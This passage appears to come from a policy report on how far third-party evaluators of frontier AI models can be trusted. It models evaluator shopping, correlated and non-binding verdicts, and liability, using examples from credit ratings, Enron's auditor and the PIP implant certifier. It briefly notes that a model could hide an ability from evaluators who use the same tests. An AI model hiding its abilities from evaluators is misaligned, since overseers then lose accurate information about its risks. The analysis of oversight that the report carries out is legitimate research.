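OpenAI has not published the evidence behind its decision, so outsiders cannot tell whose account is right. The researchers' first fear did not come true, since METR was among the evaluators OpenAI named in November. That programme's limits on access fit the second fear better, but this does not show that the dismissals caused the limits.

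The remaining employees will be more careful with documents if they think OpenAI punished a serious breach of confidentiality, but they may say less to the next evaluator if they think it punished candour towards METR. Even a justified dismissal can make them less open with evaluators if the company does not explain it.

In the embedded assessments, Apollo's evaluators have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance. The rule may protect confidential information, but it also means that a worried employee cannot approach Apollo privately. Even an unbiased evaluator could therefore miss the employee's concerns and reach a mistakenly favourable verdict.

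### An audit team that reports to the board

Some proposals would change whom internal evaluators answer to. Gomez and colleagues recommend that developers consider an internal audit function, a team that checks how the organisation manages risk and reports directly to its board. Such teams are standard at listed companies and financial firms. At an AI developer, an audit team could examine the models, the systems around them (such as access controls and monitoring), and the company's decisions, including whether managers can override a safety check.

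Having auditors report to the board would weaken one source of pressure, because they would no longer answer to the managers who want to release a model. But auditors might still own shares, and the board itself is responsible for the company's commercial success.

An audit team of company employees can see sensitive material with less risk of leaks than a fully outsourced team, but its independence is more open to doubt. Gomez and colleagues favour having a chief audit executive inside the company work with outside specialists.

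They expect audits of models to cause the most friction, because these can directly delay a release. Audits of governance cause less, since they mainly add procedures and reports. A developer could therefore set up a respectable audit team that examined committees and policies but rarely touched the decision with the most money at stake. No published study appears to have tested whether internal audit makes verdicts on frontier models more accurate. Gomez and colleagues found little sign that developers' existing assurance covers the whole organisation.

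### Are evaluators too close to the industry?

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) makes a broader charge about the AI Evaluator Forum, the association of twelve research organisations behind AEF-1. Bak-Coleman argues that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities, that the charities fund evaluators, and that staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman traces many of these links to effective altruism, a movement that has directed large philanthropic donations to AI safety, and compares the arrangement to one in which evaluators of oil or tobacco companies depend on charities linked to those industries for funding.

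The concentrated funding described earlier fits this charge. Bak-Coleman argues that the public has little reason to accept these organisations as independent, whatever their staff intend. This argument does not depend on any evaluator having given a dishonest verdict.

The best argument against banning evaluators with past ties to developers is that expertise is scarce. Testing a frontier model requires people who understand how developers train and monitor such systems, and most of them learned this at a developer or one of a few research groups. OpenAI said it asked outsiders to review, rather than repeat, its tests of one model's worst possible misuse because few organisations beyond the major developers had the necessary infrastructure and skills. A ban could leave evaluators who are independent but miss more dangerous systems.

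In the earlier formula for false passes, such a ban would lower f, the share of lenient verdicts, but raise m, the chance that an honest evaluator misses an unsafe system. In an invented example, if the ban cut f from 10% to 2% but raised m from 5% to 15%, the probability of a false pass would rise from 14.5% to 16.7%. If m rose only to 10%, the probability would fall to 11.8%. The scarcity of skill therefore matters in judging a ban, but it is a much weaker defence of the funding, since a donor does not need to know how to test a model.

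Evaluators with these ties have also published unwelcome findings. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Anthropic had given METR extensive access for the review. If METR were simply trading leniency for access, it would have had little reason to publish that disagreement.

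Critical reports are good evidence that an evaluator does not approve everything, but weak evidence against a mild bias. Suppose an honest evaluator would publish a serious criticism in 60% of assessments, and a mildly biased one in 40%. If we start by thinking the two types equally likely, one published criticism raises the probability that the evaluator is honest only from 50% to 60%. We also don't know whether METR would have used stronger words if it had needed nothing from Anthropic.

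To measure k directly, researchers would need to have evaluators with and without ties to the developer judge the same systems with the same access, and someone other than the developer would have to assign the evaluators. No published study appears to have done this for frontier models. METR's disclosures are direct evidence that relationships influenced what went into a report, but they do not show that an unsafe system passed as a result.

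Published reports also cover only assessments that developers agreed to, and sometimes only those they did not abandon. Suppose ten companies join a pilot that lets them leave silently, and an honest evaluator finds serious faults at four. If two of the four leave, the public report covers eight companies, two of them with serious faults. The apparent rate of serious faults falls from 40% to 25%, even though the evaluator was not lenient to anyone.

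## How the choice of evaluator changes the odds of a false pass

In Thurner and Hanel's model of a journal, the program draws two referees at random from the whole community. A frontier AI developer usually chooses which outside organisations test its model, and may also be able to hide a bad result, for instance by withdrawing from a pilot without announcing it. We therefore need to replace the random draw before applying the journal model to AI.

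### From a random draw to the developer's pick

Suppose a share f of the available evaluators are lenient and pass every system, while the rest are honest and never make mistakes. An unsafe system can then pass only if a lenient evaluator reviews it.

With one evaluator drawn at random, the probability of a false pass is f. If n evaluators drawn at random can each veto the release, all of them must be lenient, which has probability fⁿ. But if the developer can tell who is lenient and picks one evaluator from n candidates, it needs only one lenient candidate. The probability that all n are honest is (1 − f)ⁿ, so the probability of a false pass is

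1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

The table uses f = 0.2 and assumes that 5% of systems are unsafe.

| Rule | Formula | Chance that an unsafe system passes | Unsafe share of passed systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluator drawn at random | f | 20% | 1.0% |
| Majority vote of three | 3f²(1 − f) + f³ | 10.4% | 0.5% |
| Three evaluators, each with a veto | f³ | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| Developer picks one from five | 1 − (1 − f)⁵ | 67% | 3.4% |

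The last column is calculated for 1,000 systems, of which 50 are unsafe. All 950 safe systems pass under every rule. If the evaluator is drawn at random, 10 unsafe systems also pass, so 10 of the 960 passed systems (about 1%) are unsafe. If the developer picks the evaluator, about 34 of the 984 passed systems (about 3.5%) are unsafe. With no evaluation, the share would be 5%, so letting the developer pick loses most of the benefit of evaluation.

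The evaluators are equally honest in all four rows. Letting the developer choose among five evaluators raises the odds of a false pass as much as increasing the lenient share from 20% to 67% under a random draw. Adding evaluators lowers the odds if each has a veto, but if the developer chooses among them, going from five candidates to ten raises the chance that an unsafe system passes to 89%.

A real developer may not know which evaluators are lenient. If it can tell half the time and otherwise picks at random, the chance of a false pass with five candidates is about 44%. It can also hire evaluators one after another, keep quiet about each fail and publish the first pass. Both methods are evaluator shopping, in which a developer chooses the evaluator or report most favourable to it. The chance of a false pass within n attempts follows the same formula as when a developer knows who is lenient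 and picks from n candidates.

With about 110 days between major releases, a developer using the trial method could fit in only two six-week assessments in a row, which gives a 36% chance. It could run several at once, but that would be harder to hide. No published study appears to have documented a frontier developer shopping for an evaluator this way.

Shopping for an evaluator can produce a false pass even when every evaluator is honest, as long as they sometimes make mistakes. If each evaluator independently misses an unsafe system 5% of the time, a developer that commissions five reports on such a system and publishes the most favorable one has a 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23% chance of a false pass.

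Vetoes also stop more safe systems. Suppose honest evaluators wrongly fail 5% of safe systems. A single random evaluator then stops 4% of them, since a fifth of evaluators never fail anything, and three evaluators with vetoes stop 11.5%. In the example with 1,000 systems, the two extra vetoes prevent about 10 false passes and cause about 70 more false fails. That is worthwhile if a false pass could lead to a catastrophe, but not if it would lead to little more than embarrassing answers from a chatbot.

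### Evaluators who make the same mistakes

The 0.8% figure for three vetoes assumes that each evaluator's leniency is independent of the others'. Their leniency could be correlated if they hire from the same research groups, depend on the same donors, or use the same tests. With shared tests, a model that hides an ability from one evaluator hides it from all of them.

Miles Brundage's institute, which promotes independent audits of AI companies, shares a donor with Apollo. Both have received funding from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, according to Fortune (2026). The institute's other funders include Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for private organisations to certify AI developers, and current and former employees of frontier AI companies. A shared donor can give two organisations the same reason to be lenient, though it does not mean that they are.

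A simple model can show how much this matters. With probability ρ, a common influence makes all the evaluators behave alike, so that all are lenient (with probability f) or all are honest. Otherwise, each is lenient or honest independently. The probability that all n are lenient is then

ρf + (1 − ρ)fⁿ.

In this model, ρ is also the correlation between any two evaluators' verdicts on an unsafe system. The table again uses f = 0.2.

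| Correlation ρ | Three vetoes | Majority of three | Developer picks from five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 10.4% | 67% |
| 0.1 | 2.7% | 11.4% | 63% |
| 0.25 | 5.6% | 12.8% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 10.4% | 15.2% | 44% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Even a weak correlation of 0.1 more than triples the risk of a false pass under three vetoes. Adding more evaluators can't reduce the risk below ρf, which is 2% in this case. Five independent vetoes would cut it to 0.03%, but with a correlation of 0.1 it stays at about 2%. Finding one evaluator with different funders and methods would then reduce the risk more than adding several similar ones.

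The more correlated evaluators' verdicts are, the less a developer gains by shopping for a favourable evaluator. If all the evaluators would give the same verdict, the choice makes no difference. Nobody appears to have estimated this correlation, ρ, for the organisations that test frontier models. Estimating it would require several of them to judge the same systems separately, which developers rarely arrange.

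### Verdicts that do not bind

Most third-party evaluators of frontier models can only advise the developer. Let P be the probability that the evaluators pass an unsafe system, and h the probability that the developer heeds a fail. The system reaches the public with probability

P + (1 − P) × (1 − h).

If the developer heeds 70% of fails, one randomly chosen evaluator leaves a 44% chance of release. Three evaluators who report a fail unless all are lenient would almost never pass the system themselves, but they still leave a 31% chance of release. With a developer who heeds 90% of fails, a single evaluator leaves only a 28% chance. Adding evaluators therefore helps little when the developer often overrules them.

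Publication can make a fail harder to ignore, because customers, journalists and regulators learn of it. If the developer can keep the report private, outsiders cannot judge the favourable reports they see. In the earlier example, the chance that a system with a published pass is unsafe is 1% if the developer used one random evaluator and 3.4% if it picked from five. The two reports could be identical, so a reader needs to know how many evaluators the developer approached and what the others found.

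### The developer in the editor's chair

A journal editor chooses the referees and decides what to do with their advice. Thurner and Hanel's model left the editor out, but *Editorial behaviors in peer review* (Wang, Kong and colleagues, 2016) extended it to include one. In this version, a fair editor assigns reviewers at random, while a biased editor sends friends' papers to reviewers in the same circle, who accept anything that reaches 90% of the normal standard.

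With three reviewers and a majority vote, the quality of accepted papers fell by 11% when 10% of editors were biased, compared with 7% when the same share of reviewers were. Wang and colleagues' averages for the editors, 130.5 without bias and 118.4 with it, imply a fall of only about 9%, which is still larger than the fall for reviewers. Once 20% of editors were biased, the average accepted paper was worse than the average submission.

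A discount of one tenth does a lot of damage here, but with a standard of about 130 it amounts to 13 points, which is more than one standard deviation of submitted quality at the start of the simulation. The standard also follows the quality of recently accepted papers, so favours for friends probably lower it for everyone else.

According to Wang and colleagues, editors and reviewers differ because a journal can dilute a biased reviewer's influence by adding more reviewers. Extra reviewers protect less against a biased editor, who chooses them too. Wang and colleagues suggest having several editors.

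The voting rule also affected how many papers of below-average quality got in. When one favourable review out of three was enough, 405 did, compared with 146 under majority rule and 21 when all three reviewers had to agree. The false-pass formulas give the same order, with the highest chance of a false pass when one lenient verdict is enough and the lowest when every evaluator has a veto.

Like an editor, an AI developer chooses the outside evaluators, sets their time and access, and decides whether to release the model. It is also the author, so it has an interest in every verdict on its models. Wang and colleagues' editors have friends among only some of the authors, which makes their 10% figure a poor guide to how often a developer's interests are involved.

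Some proposed laws would leave the developer in this position. Governments would license independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that certify developers against set safety outcomes. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points out that developers would typically choose and pay the IVO that certifies them.

But a developer does not always want a lenient evaluator. An unsafe release can damage the developer's business, and sceptical customers put more trust in a pass from an evaluator known to be strict. How much a developer can gain from leniency depends partly on how closely its audience looks at who did the testing.

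### Honest agencies can still produce inflated ratings

Economists have modelled that audience in the market for credit ratings. Agencies such as Moody's and S&P grade how likely a bond is to be repaid. The bond's issuer, the organisation that sells it, usually pays for the grade, and a high grade lets it borrow more cheaply.

In Skreta and Veldkamp's 2009 model, as summarised in *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010), rating agencies report their findings truthfully but have imprecise information, so two agencies can rate the same bond differently. The issuer chooses which ratings to publish, and some investors do not allow for this choice. Published ratings are therefore too high on average, even though no agency inflates its ratings.

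Picking the highest of several ratings inflates the result more when the ratings are less precise. Suppose each agency's errors follow a bell curve centred on the right answer, with a standard deviation of one notch on the rating scale. The higher of two ratings is too high by 0.56 notches on average, and the highest of three by 0.85. Doubling the size of the errors doubles the inflation. Issuers of simple bonds have little to gain from shopping, because the agencies nearly agree, but issuers of complex products can gain a lot.

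Tests of frontier models are more like ratings of complex products. If competent evaluators can defend scores as different as Astra's two for hands-on biology knowledge, a developer can benefit from choosing its evaluator even when all the evaluators are honest.

Bolton and colleagues (*Journal of Finance*, 2012) also let agencies lie in their model. A bond is equally likely to be good or bad. Good bonds never default, and bad ones sometimes do. The agency sets its fee and then receives a private signal about the bond that is right more often than not. It shows the issuer a proposed rating. The issuer pays only if it decides to publish the rating, and no issuer pays for a bad one.

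"Trusting" investors take published ratings at face value and draw no conclusion from a missing one. "Sophisticated" investors understand what the agency and issuer have to gain. If a bond defaults after the agency knowingly overrated it, all investors ignore that agency from then on. An agency that sees a bad signal therefore gives a good rating anyway when

fee > (chance that the signal is right) × (chance that a bad bond defaults) × (future profits at stake).

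If the signal is right 80% of the time and a quarter of bad bonds default, the first two terms multiply to 0.2, so the agency lies whenever the fee is more than a fifth of the future profits it would lose if investors caught it.

Rating inflation is more likely in a boom, when bad bonds default less often and the agency can charge more for a good rating because more investors are trusting. It is also more likely for large issuers and those that return often. A more precise signal has mixed effects, because it makes a good rating more valuable but also makes a lie more likely to be discovered.

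Competition between rating agencies can raise the odds of a false pass. Investors could learn more from two ratings than from one, but the issuer also gets two chances at a good rating. With signals that are right 80% of the time, one honest agency gives a bad bond a good rating 20% of the time. With two, at least one does so 36% of the time (1 − 0.8², as with evaluator shopping). Bolton and colleagues found that, under a broad range of conditions, two agencies were less efficient than a monopoly because the issuer could buy only the favourable ratings and sell the bond to trusting investors.

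In their model, paying agencies in advance, whatever the result, removes the reason to lie but does not stop issuers from shopping for the best rating. Agencies would also have to disclose every rating they produce. AI evaluators mostly meet the payment condition already, although the hope of another contract or more access may still act like a fee for a good verdict. Full disclosure is much further off, because developers can often keep findings private.

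The threat to a rating agency's reputation also depends on someone discovering that it lied. A bond eventually defaults or is repaid, but the harm from an unsafe model may be hard to trace. An evaluator may therefore have less to fear from a false pass than a rating agency has from a default.

### Shopping and imitation in the bond market

There is evidence that bond issuers shop for favourable ratings. *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?* estimated how generous each agency tended to be towards each company, and found that new bonds were more likely to carry ratings from the agencies that favoured the issuer. The pattern was strongest for bonds with a single rating, and for complex bonds that are hard to rate. Issuers often delayed the less favourable ratings until after they had sold the bond. Investors partly protected themselves by demanding higher interest on bonds with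 inflated ratings, but people harmed by an unsafe AI model have no similar way to be paid for the extra risk.

The European Union tried to limit rating shopping by requiring at least two published ratings for structured products, which are bonds backed by pools of other debts. Karimov, Kara and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Regulatory Changes on Rating Shopping and Rating Catering Behavior*, studied 12,469 portions of these products issued between 1998 and 2018 and found that signs of shopping persisted after the reforms. They point out that an issuer can still obtain three ratings and hide the worst.

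A rule that requires two favourable reports gives much less protection if the developer can discard others. If 20% of evaluators are lenient and two chosen at random must both pass a system, an unsafe system passes 4% of the time. If the developer can commission three reports and publish the best two, the chance is 10.4%, the same as when a majority of three evaluators must pass it. With five reports, the chance is 26%.

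Agencies can also relax their own standards to keep up with a more lenient competitor, which economists call rating catering. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013) looked for it in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, using collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), structured products that lost huge sums in the 2007–2009 financial crisis. Moody's and S&P nearly always agreed on which portions of a CDO deserved the top rating, AAA. In a sample of 2,790 CDOs, AAA portions rated by both agencies defaulted more often than those rated by only one. If the agencies' judgements had been independent, a second AAA should have been a sign of extra safety.

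Griffin and colleagues compared the assumptions behind the ratings for 716 of the CDOs. The agencies' estimates of default probability for the same product differed by 30% on average, so the agreement on AAA did not come from similar analysis. When Moody's model allowed 10% more AAA debt than S&P's, S&P added about 7% to the result of its own model. In the opposite case, Moody's added about 3.5%. Larger initial adjustments predicted more downgrades, which suggests that the adjustments did not reflect better information.

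Eric Kolchinsky, who had managed a rating team at Moody's, told the official inquiry into the crisis that he had refused one particularly questionable deal. The banker brought in another agency and still got two AAA ratings.

The evidence is mixed. Griffin and colleagues cite earlier research on asset-backed securities, a broader group of products, which found that those with only one rating were downgraded more often. This would happen if agencies rated honestly but issuers chose the most favourable rating. Griffin and colleagues' own statistics also only approximate how the two agencies influenced each other. Karimov and colleagues found that after the European reforms, investors no longer demanded extra interest when agencies agreed. This suggests that investors worried less about catering, though the crisis itself may have changed their behaviour.

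Catering would be worse for AI safety than correlation caused by shared methods, because it would make evaluators more lenient as well as more alike. If it raised f from 0.2 to 0.3 and ρ from 0 to 0.5, the chance of a false pass under three vetoes would rise from 0.8% to 16%. An evaluator could cater without changing any test result, for example by moving the threshold at which it calls a risk unacceptable.

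### When issuers began to pay

Rating agencies used to charge investors. Moody's began charging issuers instead in 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds from 1971 to 1978. Moody's ratings were higher than S&P's while only Moody's charged issuers. After S&P switched, its ratings rose to match Moody's.

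The average rise was about 20% of a rating category, enough to cut an issuer's interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points. Ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid a larger fee or had more to gain from a better rating. Because Jiang and colleagues compared ratings of the same bonds, a general improvement in the bond market cannot explain the result.

Higher ratings can still be more accurate if the earlier ones were too harsh. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examined the same change and found that agencies paid by issuers became better and faster at predicting default than those paid by investors. It attributes this to the additional private information an agency gets through a contract with the issuer. AI evaluators with close ties to a developer face a similar trade-off between leniency and access.

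More recent comparisons suggest that who pays a rating agency matters less than which agency it is. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, compared three agencies paid by issuers with Egan-Jones, which investors pay, and found that neither way of paying was better overall. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate.

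Other business between the agency and the issuer can also affect ratings. *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest* reports that agencies in India rated issuers 0.3 notches higher if those issuers also bought other services from them. These issuers defaulted more often than others with the same rating, and both effects grew with the amount paid. This is a closer parallel to Apollo's planned product sales than the 1974 change is. It is a reason to disclose product sales along with evaluation fees, though it does not show that Apollo's verdicts have changed.

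Evaluators may be most lenient with their most profitable clients. Herpfer and Maturana (2025), in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, found that rating agencies were slower to downgrade companies whose loans would become more expensive after a downgrade, especially when those companies were among the agency's most profitable clients. A handful of developers build most frontier models, so an evaluator that charges them would struggle to avoid depending on a few large clients.

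The simplest arrangement, having a system's users pay the evaluator, fails if users also want a lenient verdict. Drexler and Polacek (2026), in *Market Knows Best*, studied private ratings of bonds held by American life insurers. Only the regulator and the investor who pays for such a rating see it. But regulators require insurers to hold more capital against bonds with worse ratings, so insurers gain from inflated ratings.

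After regulators proposed new capital rules in 2017, the insurers facing the largest increases in capital requirements turned to private ratings the most. Life insurers' holdings of privately rated bonds grew tenfold, to $478 billion in 2025. Drexler and Polacek estimate that these ratings were too high by about one notch overall, and by three notches for bonds rated relatively safe. A law that protected businesses from lawsuits when they used certified AI models could give them a similar reason to prefer a lenient evaluator, even if they paid for the evaluation themselves.

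## How liability changes an evaluator's calculation

In Thurner and Hanel's model, a referee loses nothing by accepting a bad paper, and real referees lose very little. They are usually anonymous and unpaid, and the worst likely consequence of a poor report is that the editor stops asking for more. But if a firm audits accounts or certifies products, injured customers or investors can sue it, a regulator can fine or bar it, and clients can leave. This is the main way the analogy between journal referees and AI evaluators fails, because a large enough penalty can outweigh anything an evaluator gains from leniency.

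### When a false pass pays

Suppose an evaluator knows that a system is unsafe. Let G be what it gains by passing the system anyway, p the chance that someone discovers the error and traces it to the evaluator, L the legal penalty, and R the future business it would then lose. A purely self-interested evaluator gives a false pass when

G > p(L + R).

Bolton and colleagues' condition for a dishonest credit rating has the same form, but the only penalty in it is lost future profit.

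Suppose G is $5 million. In the earlier example of contract renewals, a harsh verdict cost the evaluator three years' fees, so this evaluator would charge about $1.7 million a year. The false pass is profitable unless L + R exceeds $100 million if p is 5%, or $500 million if p is 1%.

An evaluator with $20 million in assets cannot pay $100 million. It loses what it has and closes. If A stands for its assets, the condition becomes

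G > p(min(L, A) + R).

Ignoring future business, the expected cost of the false pass is at most 5% of $20 million, or $1 million, which is a fifth of the gain. Raising the legal penalty from $20 million to $2 billion makes no difference, because the evaluator can't pay more than $20 million. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof. Even if the evaluator also stood to lose $30 million in future business, the expected cost would be only $2.5 million.

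Evaluators are rarely certain that a system is unsafe. If q is the probability that the system is unsafe, the evaluator compares G with q × p(L + R). The table keeps G at $5 million and p at 5%, and assumes that the evaluator could pay.

| Total penalty (L + R) | The evaluator fails a system if the chance that it is unsafe is above |
|---|---|
| $50 million | Never fails it |
| $125 million | 80% |
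| $1 billion | 10% |
| $10 billion | 1% |

A penalty of $125 million is enough to deter a deliberate lie, but an evaluator who is 70% sure that a system is dangerous still does better by passing it.

### Why the risk of being caught is low in AI

The chance p is the product of three chances. The unsafe system has to cause harm that someone notices, investigators have to connect the harm to the system, and the victims have to show that the evaluator's error contributed. If these chances are 50%, 40% and 25%, p is 5%.

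For frontier AI, each of them may be low. The worst harms are rare and may come years after the verdict. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) describes the costs that advanced AI imposes on outsiders as difficult to estimate reliably. A model is also only one of several causes of harm. If a criminal uses it to build a weapon, the criminal's skill, the developer's decision to release the model and the work of other evaluators all play a part.

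The system may also have changed since the evaluation. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep adjusting their models and the software around them. An evaluator could then argue that it had never tested the system that did the damage.

Most assessments also have a narrow scope, like Apollo's work at OpenAI and the AI Security Institute's tests of Astra. Stating such limits is honest and helps readers, but it reduces what anyone can hold the evaluator responsible for.

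A contract can further reduce an evaluator's expected liability by disclaiming or capping it. Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually grant deep access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms are rarely public, so outsiders cannot tell how common these clauses are. A disclaimer in a contract with the developer does not automatically bind an injured third party, but that person would first have to persuade a court that the evaluator owed them a duty.

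The final obstacle is the evaluator's limited ability to pay. Many AI evaluators are nonprofits or young companies. Apollo's $2.2 million grant, for example, would cover only a small fraction of the damages from a serious accident.

Low odds of being caught also give an honest evaluator little financial reason to take more care. Suppose an extra test would cut the chance of missing an unsafe system from 5% to 2%, that 1% of systems are unsafe, and that the total penalty is $100 million. The test saves the evaluator an expected

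0.01 × 0.03 × 0.05 × $100 million = $1,500,

which would not pay for many hours of a specialist's time. If an unsafe release does $10 billion of damage, the same test is worth $3 million to the public.

### When evaluators fear lawsuits too much

A very large penalty causes the opposite problem. In the last row of the table, the evaluator fails a system that it considers 98% likely to be safe. That could be the right decision if the possible harm is enormous, but the evaluator's threshold depends on its own gains and penalties, not on the benefits and harms to the public.

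Suppose a safe release is worth $1 billion to the public and an unsafe one costs it $9 billion. The public is then best served if the evaluator stops any system with more than a 10% chance of being unsafe. In the example, a $1 billion penalty happens to produce this threshold because the chance of being caught is 5%. If that chance were 20%, the evaluator would stop any system with more than a 2.5% chance of being unsafe.

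Failing safe systems can also make true warnings less useful. If 10 of 1,000 systems are unsafe, an evaluator that fails 95% of the unsafe systems and 5% of the safe ones fails 59 systems, about 16% of them unsafe. If fear of lawsuits leads it to fail 99% of the unsafe systems and 30% of the safe ones, it fails about 307, only about 3% of them unsafe.

A developer who can overrule the evaluator may then ignore more of its fail verdicts. If the developer used to heed 90% of them and now heeds 60%, the chance that an unsafe system reaches the public rises from 14.5% to about 41%, even though the evaluator catches more unsafe systems than before.

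An evaluator can also avoid both errors by saying very little. A report that lists the tests, notes that time was short and draws no conclusion is hard to prove wrong. Readers may not know whether the evaluator wrote it this way because the evidence was weak or because its lawyers were worried about liability.

### Arthur Andersen after Enron

Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms and audited the energy company Enron. In 2000, Enron paid it $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. In November 2001, Enron admitted that it had overstated its profits since 1997 by nearly $600 million. It filed for bankruptcy the following month.

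In June 2002, a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice because its staff had destroyed documents about Enron. The trial did not decide whether the audits had been dishonest. The fine was only $500,000, about 1% of a year's fees from Enron, but clients had been leaving for months and a convicted firm could not keep auditing listed companies. Andersen gave up that work by the end of August. A year earlier it had employed about 85,000 people and earned $9.3 billion.

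The US Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in May 2005, too late to save the business. It held in *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* that the trial judge's instructions had allowed the jury to convict without finding that anyone at the firm knew they were doing wrong.

In the false-pass condition, L was tiny and R was almost the whole firm. Even if we count R as only one year's revenue, the expected loss exceeded the year's fees from Enron once p was above about 0.6%. A firm that weighed these amounts should have been very careful with Enron's accounts.

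But the gains and losses in this calculation fall on different people within a firm. A partner whose career depends on one large client has a lot to gain from keeping it, while partners in other cities bear most of the loss if the firm collapses. The Enron auditors may also have thought discovery very unlikely, or believed that the accounts were acceptable. The same split between personal gain and shared loss can arise at an AI evaluator whose project leader hopes to work for the developer.

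Andersen's collapse did little to compensate investors. Enron's shareholders recovered about $7.2 billion through a class action, mostly from banks. Andersen paid $72.5 million of that, or 1%. The collapse also left only four accounting firms large enough to audit most multinational companies, which makes it harder for a regulator to close another. Even fewer organisations can test frontier models in depth, so a regulator might hesitate to bar one that had been careless.

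### TÜV Rheinland and the PIP implants

TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, stayed in business after certifying a fraudulent manufacturer, although court cases over its liability lasted more than a decade. The manufacturer, Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), sold almost a million breast implants between 2001 and 2010. From late 2002, it filled implants with a cheap, unapproved gel. TÜV was PIP's "notified body", a private organisation that a European government authorises to check medical devices. The independent verification organisations (IVOs) proposed for AI would have a similar role.

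TÜV inspected PIP thirteen times between October 1997 and January 2010 without finding a breach of the rules, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. French government inspectors discovered the gel in March 2010. PIP went into liquidation that month, so the women who sued for damages turned to TÜV. Fox Business' *French court says German company does not have to compensate women* reports that they initially sought at least €50 million.

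The most damaging evidence was in PIP's purchasing records. In 2004, PIP bought none of the approved gel but made about 20,000 implants. It had deleted its purchases of the unapproved gel from the database but had not falsified its purchase figures for the approved gel, according to *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by France's highest civil court. Employees hid the unapproved gel only when they knew auditors were coming, so a surprise visit would have exposed it.

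TÜV replied that its job was to check PIP's procedures, not to test implants or reconcile accounts. It also argued that, until late 2009, PIP's implants had ruptured about as often as other manufacturers'. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) points out that the criminal courts had found the company to be a victim of PIP's fraud.

The European Union's highest court ruled in 2017 that a notified body has no general duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or read business records, but must act if there are signs that a device may not meet the rules. The argument was then about whether TÜV had seen, or should have seen, such a sign.

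French courts disagreed about whether TÜV was liable. In 2013, a commercial court in Toulon held it liable and awarded about 1,700 women provisional payments of €3,400 each. TÜV had paid €5.8 million by July 2015, when an appeal court found no fault in its work. The Cour de cassation overturned that decision in 2018 (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2021).

In a separate case, the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence held TÜV liable in February 2021. It accepted the claims of 13,456 women but rejected those of 6,205 others because their documents did not prove that they had the certified model, according to the court's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021). DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) gives the award as €3,000 for each plaintiff.

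In May 2023, the Cour de cassation upheld the finding that TÜV had failed in its duties of control, prudence and vigilance. But it cancelled the order to compensate the plaintiffs for all their losses, because the appeal court had contradicted itself. That court had blamed TÜV for implants sold since April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and the auditors should have noticed the missing gel in November 2004. The case went to another appeal court, in Lyon. An AI evaluator's liability could similarly depend on when a competent tester would have found the fault.

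Later French rulings have also gone against TÜV. In January 2024, a court ordered it to pay more than €10 million to 605 of 1,319 plaintiffs, according to Implant-Register's *Testing company to pay more than ten million euros* (2024). Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) cites further decisions that year on when the certifier can be liable.

German courts reached the opposite conclusion about the same certifier. TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023) reports more than 240 German decisions dismissing claims against the company, as well as rejections by Belgian, Italian and Spanish courts. With the law this unsettled, TÜV would have had little reason in 2004 to expect a large penalty.

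The penalty has also been small for a company of TÜV's size. At €3,000 each, the 13,456 women would receive about €40 million in provisional payments. An earlier order, reported by Medical Xpress (2018), required a €60 million deposit for 20,000 women. TÜV's revenue grew from €1.73 billion in 2014 to €2.71 billion in 2024, according to *Weltweit erfolgreich* (2025), and its operating profit nearly doubled. The scandal may have cost it some clients despite this growth, since the group also inspects vehicles, factories and other things, but it clearly lost far less business than Andersen did.

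If all of the estimated 400,000 victims had received €3,000, the bill would have been €1.2 billion, more than five times TÜV's 2024 operating profit. Most did not receive that amount, and more than 18 years passed between the 2004 audit and the 2023 ruling. At an interest rate of 5%, a penalty of €100 million due in 18 years is worth about €42 million today, and the employees who did the work may have left by then.

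The 2023 ruling found that TÜV had been careless, but did not find that it passed PIP to keep a client. In the formula for false passes, the case therefore bears more on m, the chance that an honest evaluator misses an unsafe system, than on f, the share of verdicts that are lenient. Liability can lower m by making inspectors compare the purchasing records with the production figures, but only if they expect to pay damages for skipping that check.

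### Credit ratings after the Dodd-Frank Act

Andersen and TÜV are single cases, but the US Dodd-Frank Act raised liability for all credit rating agencies at once in July 2010. Until then, agencies had successfully defended their ratings as opinions protected by the right to free speech. To win, an investor had to show that an agency knew a rating was false or recklessly ignored whether it was accurate. Under the new law, it was enough to show that the agency had knowingly or recklessly failed to make a reasonable investigation. The law also made it easier for the SEC, the financial regulator, to impose penalties.

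Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank act on credit ratings*, compared 18,606 corporate bond ratings from before the law with 8,019 from after it. They expected agencies either to investigate more carefully or to protect themselves with lower ratings. Investors and regulators are unlikely to challenge a rating that turns out too low.

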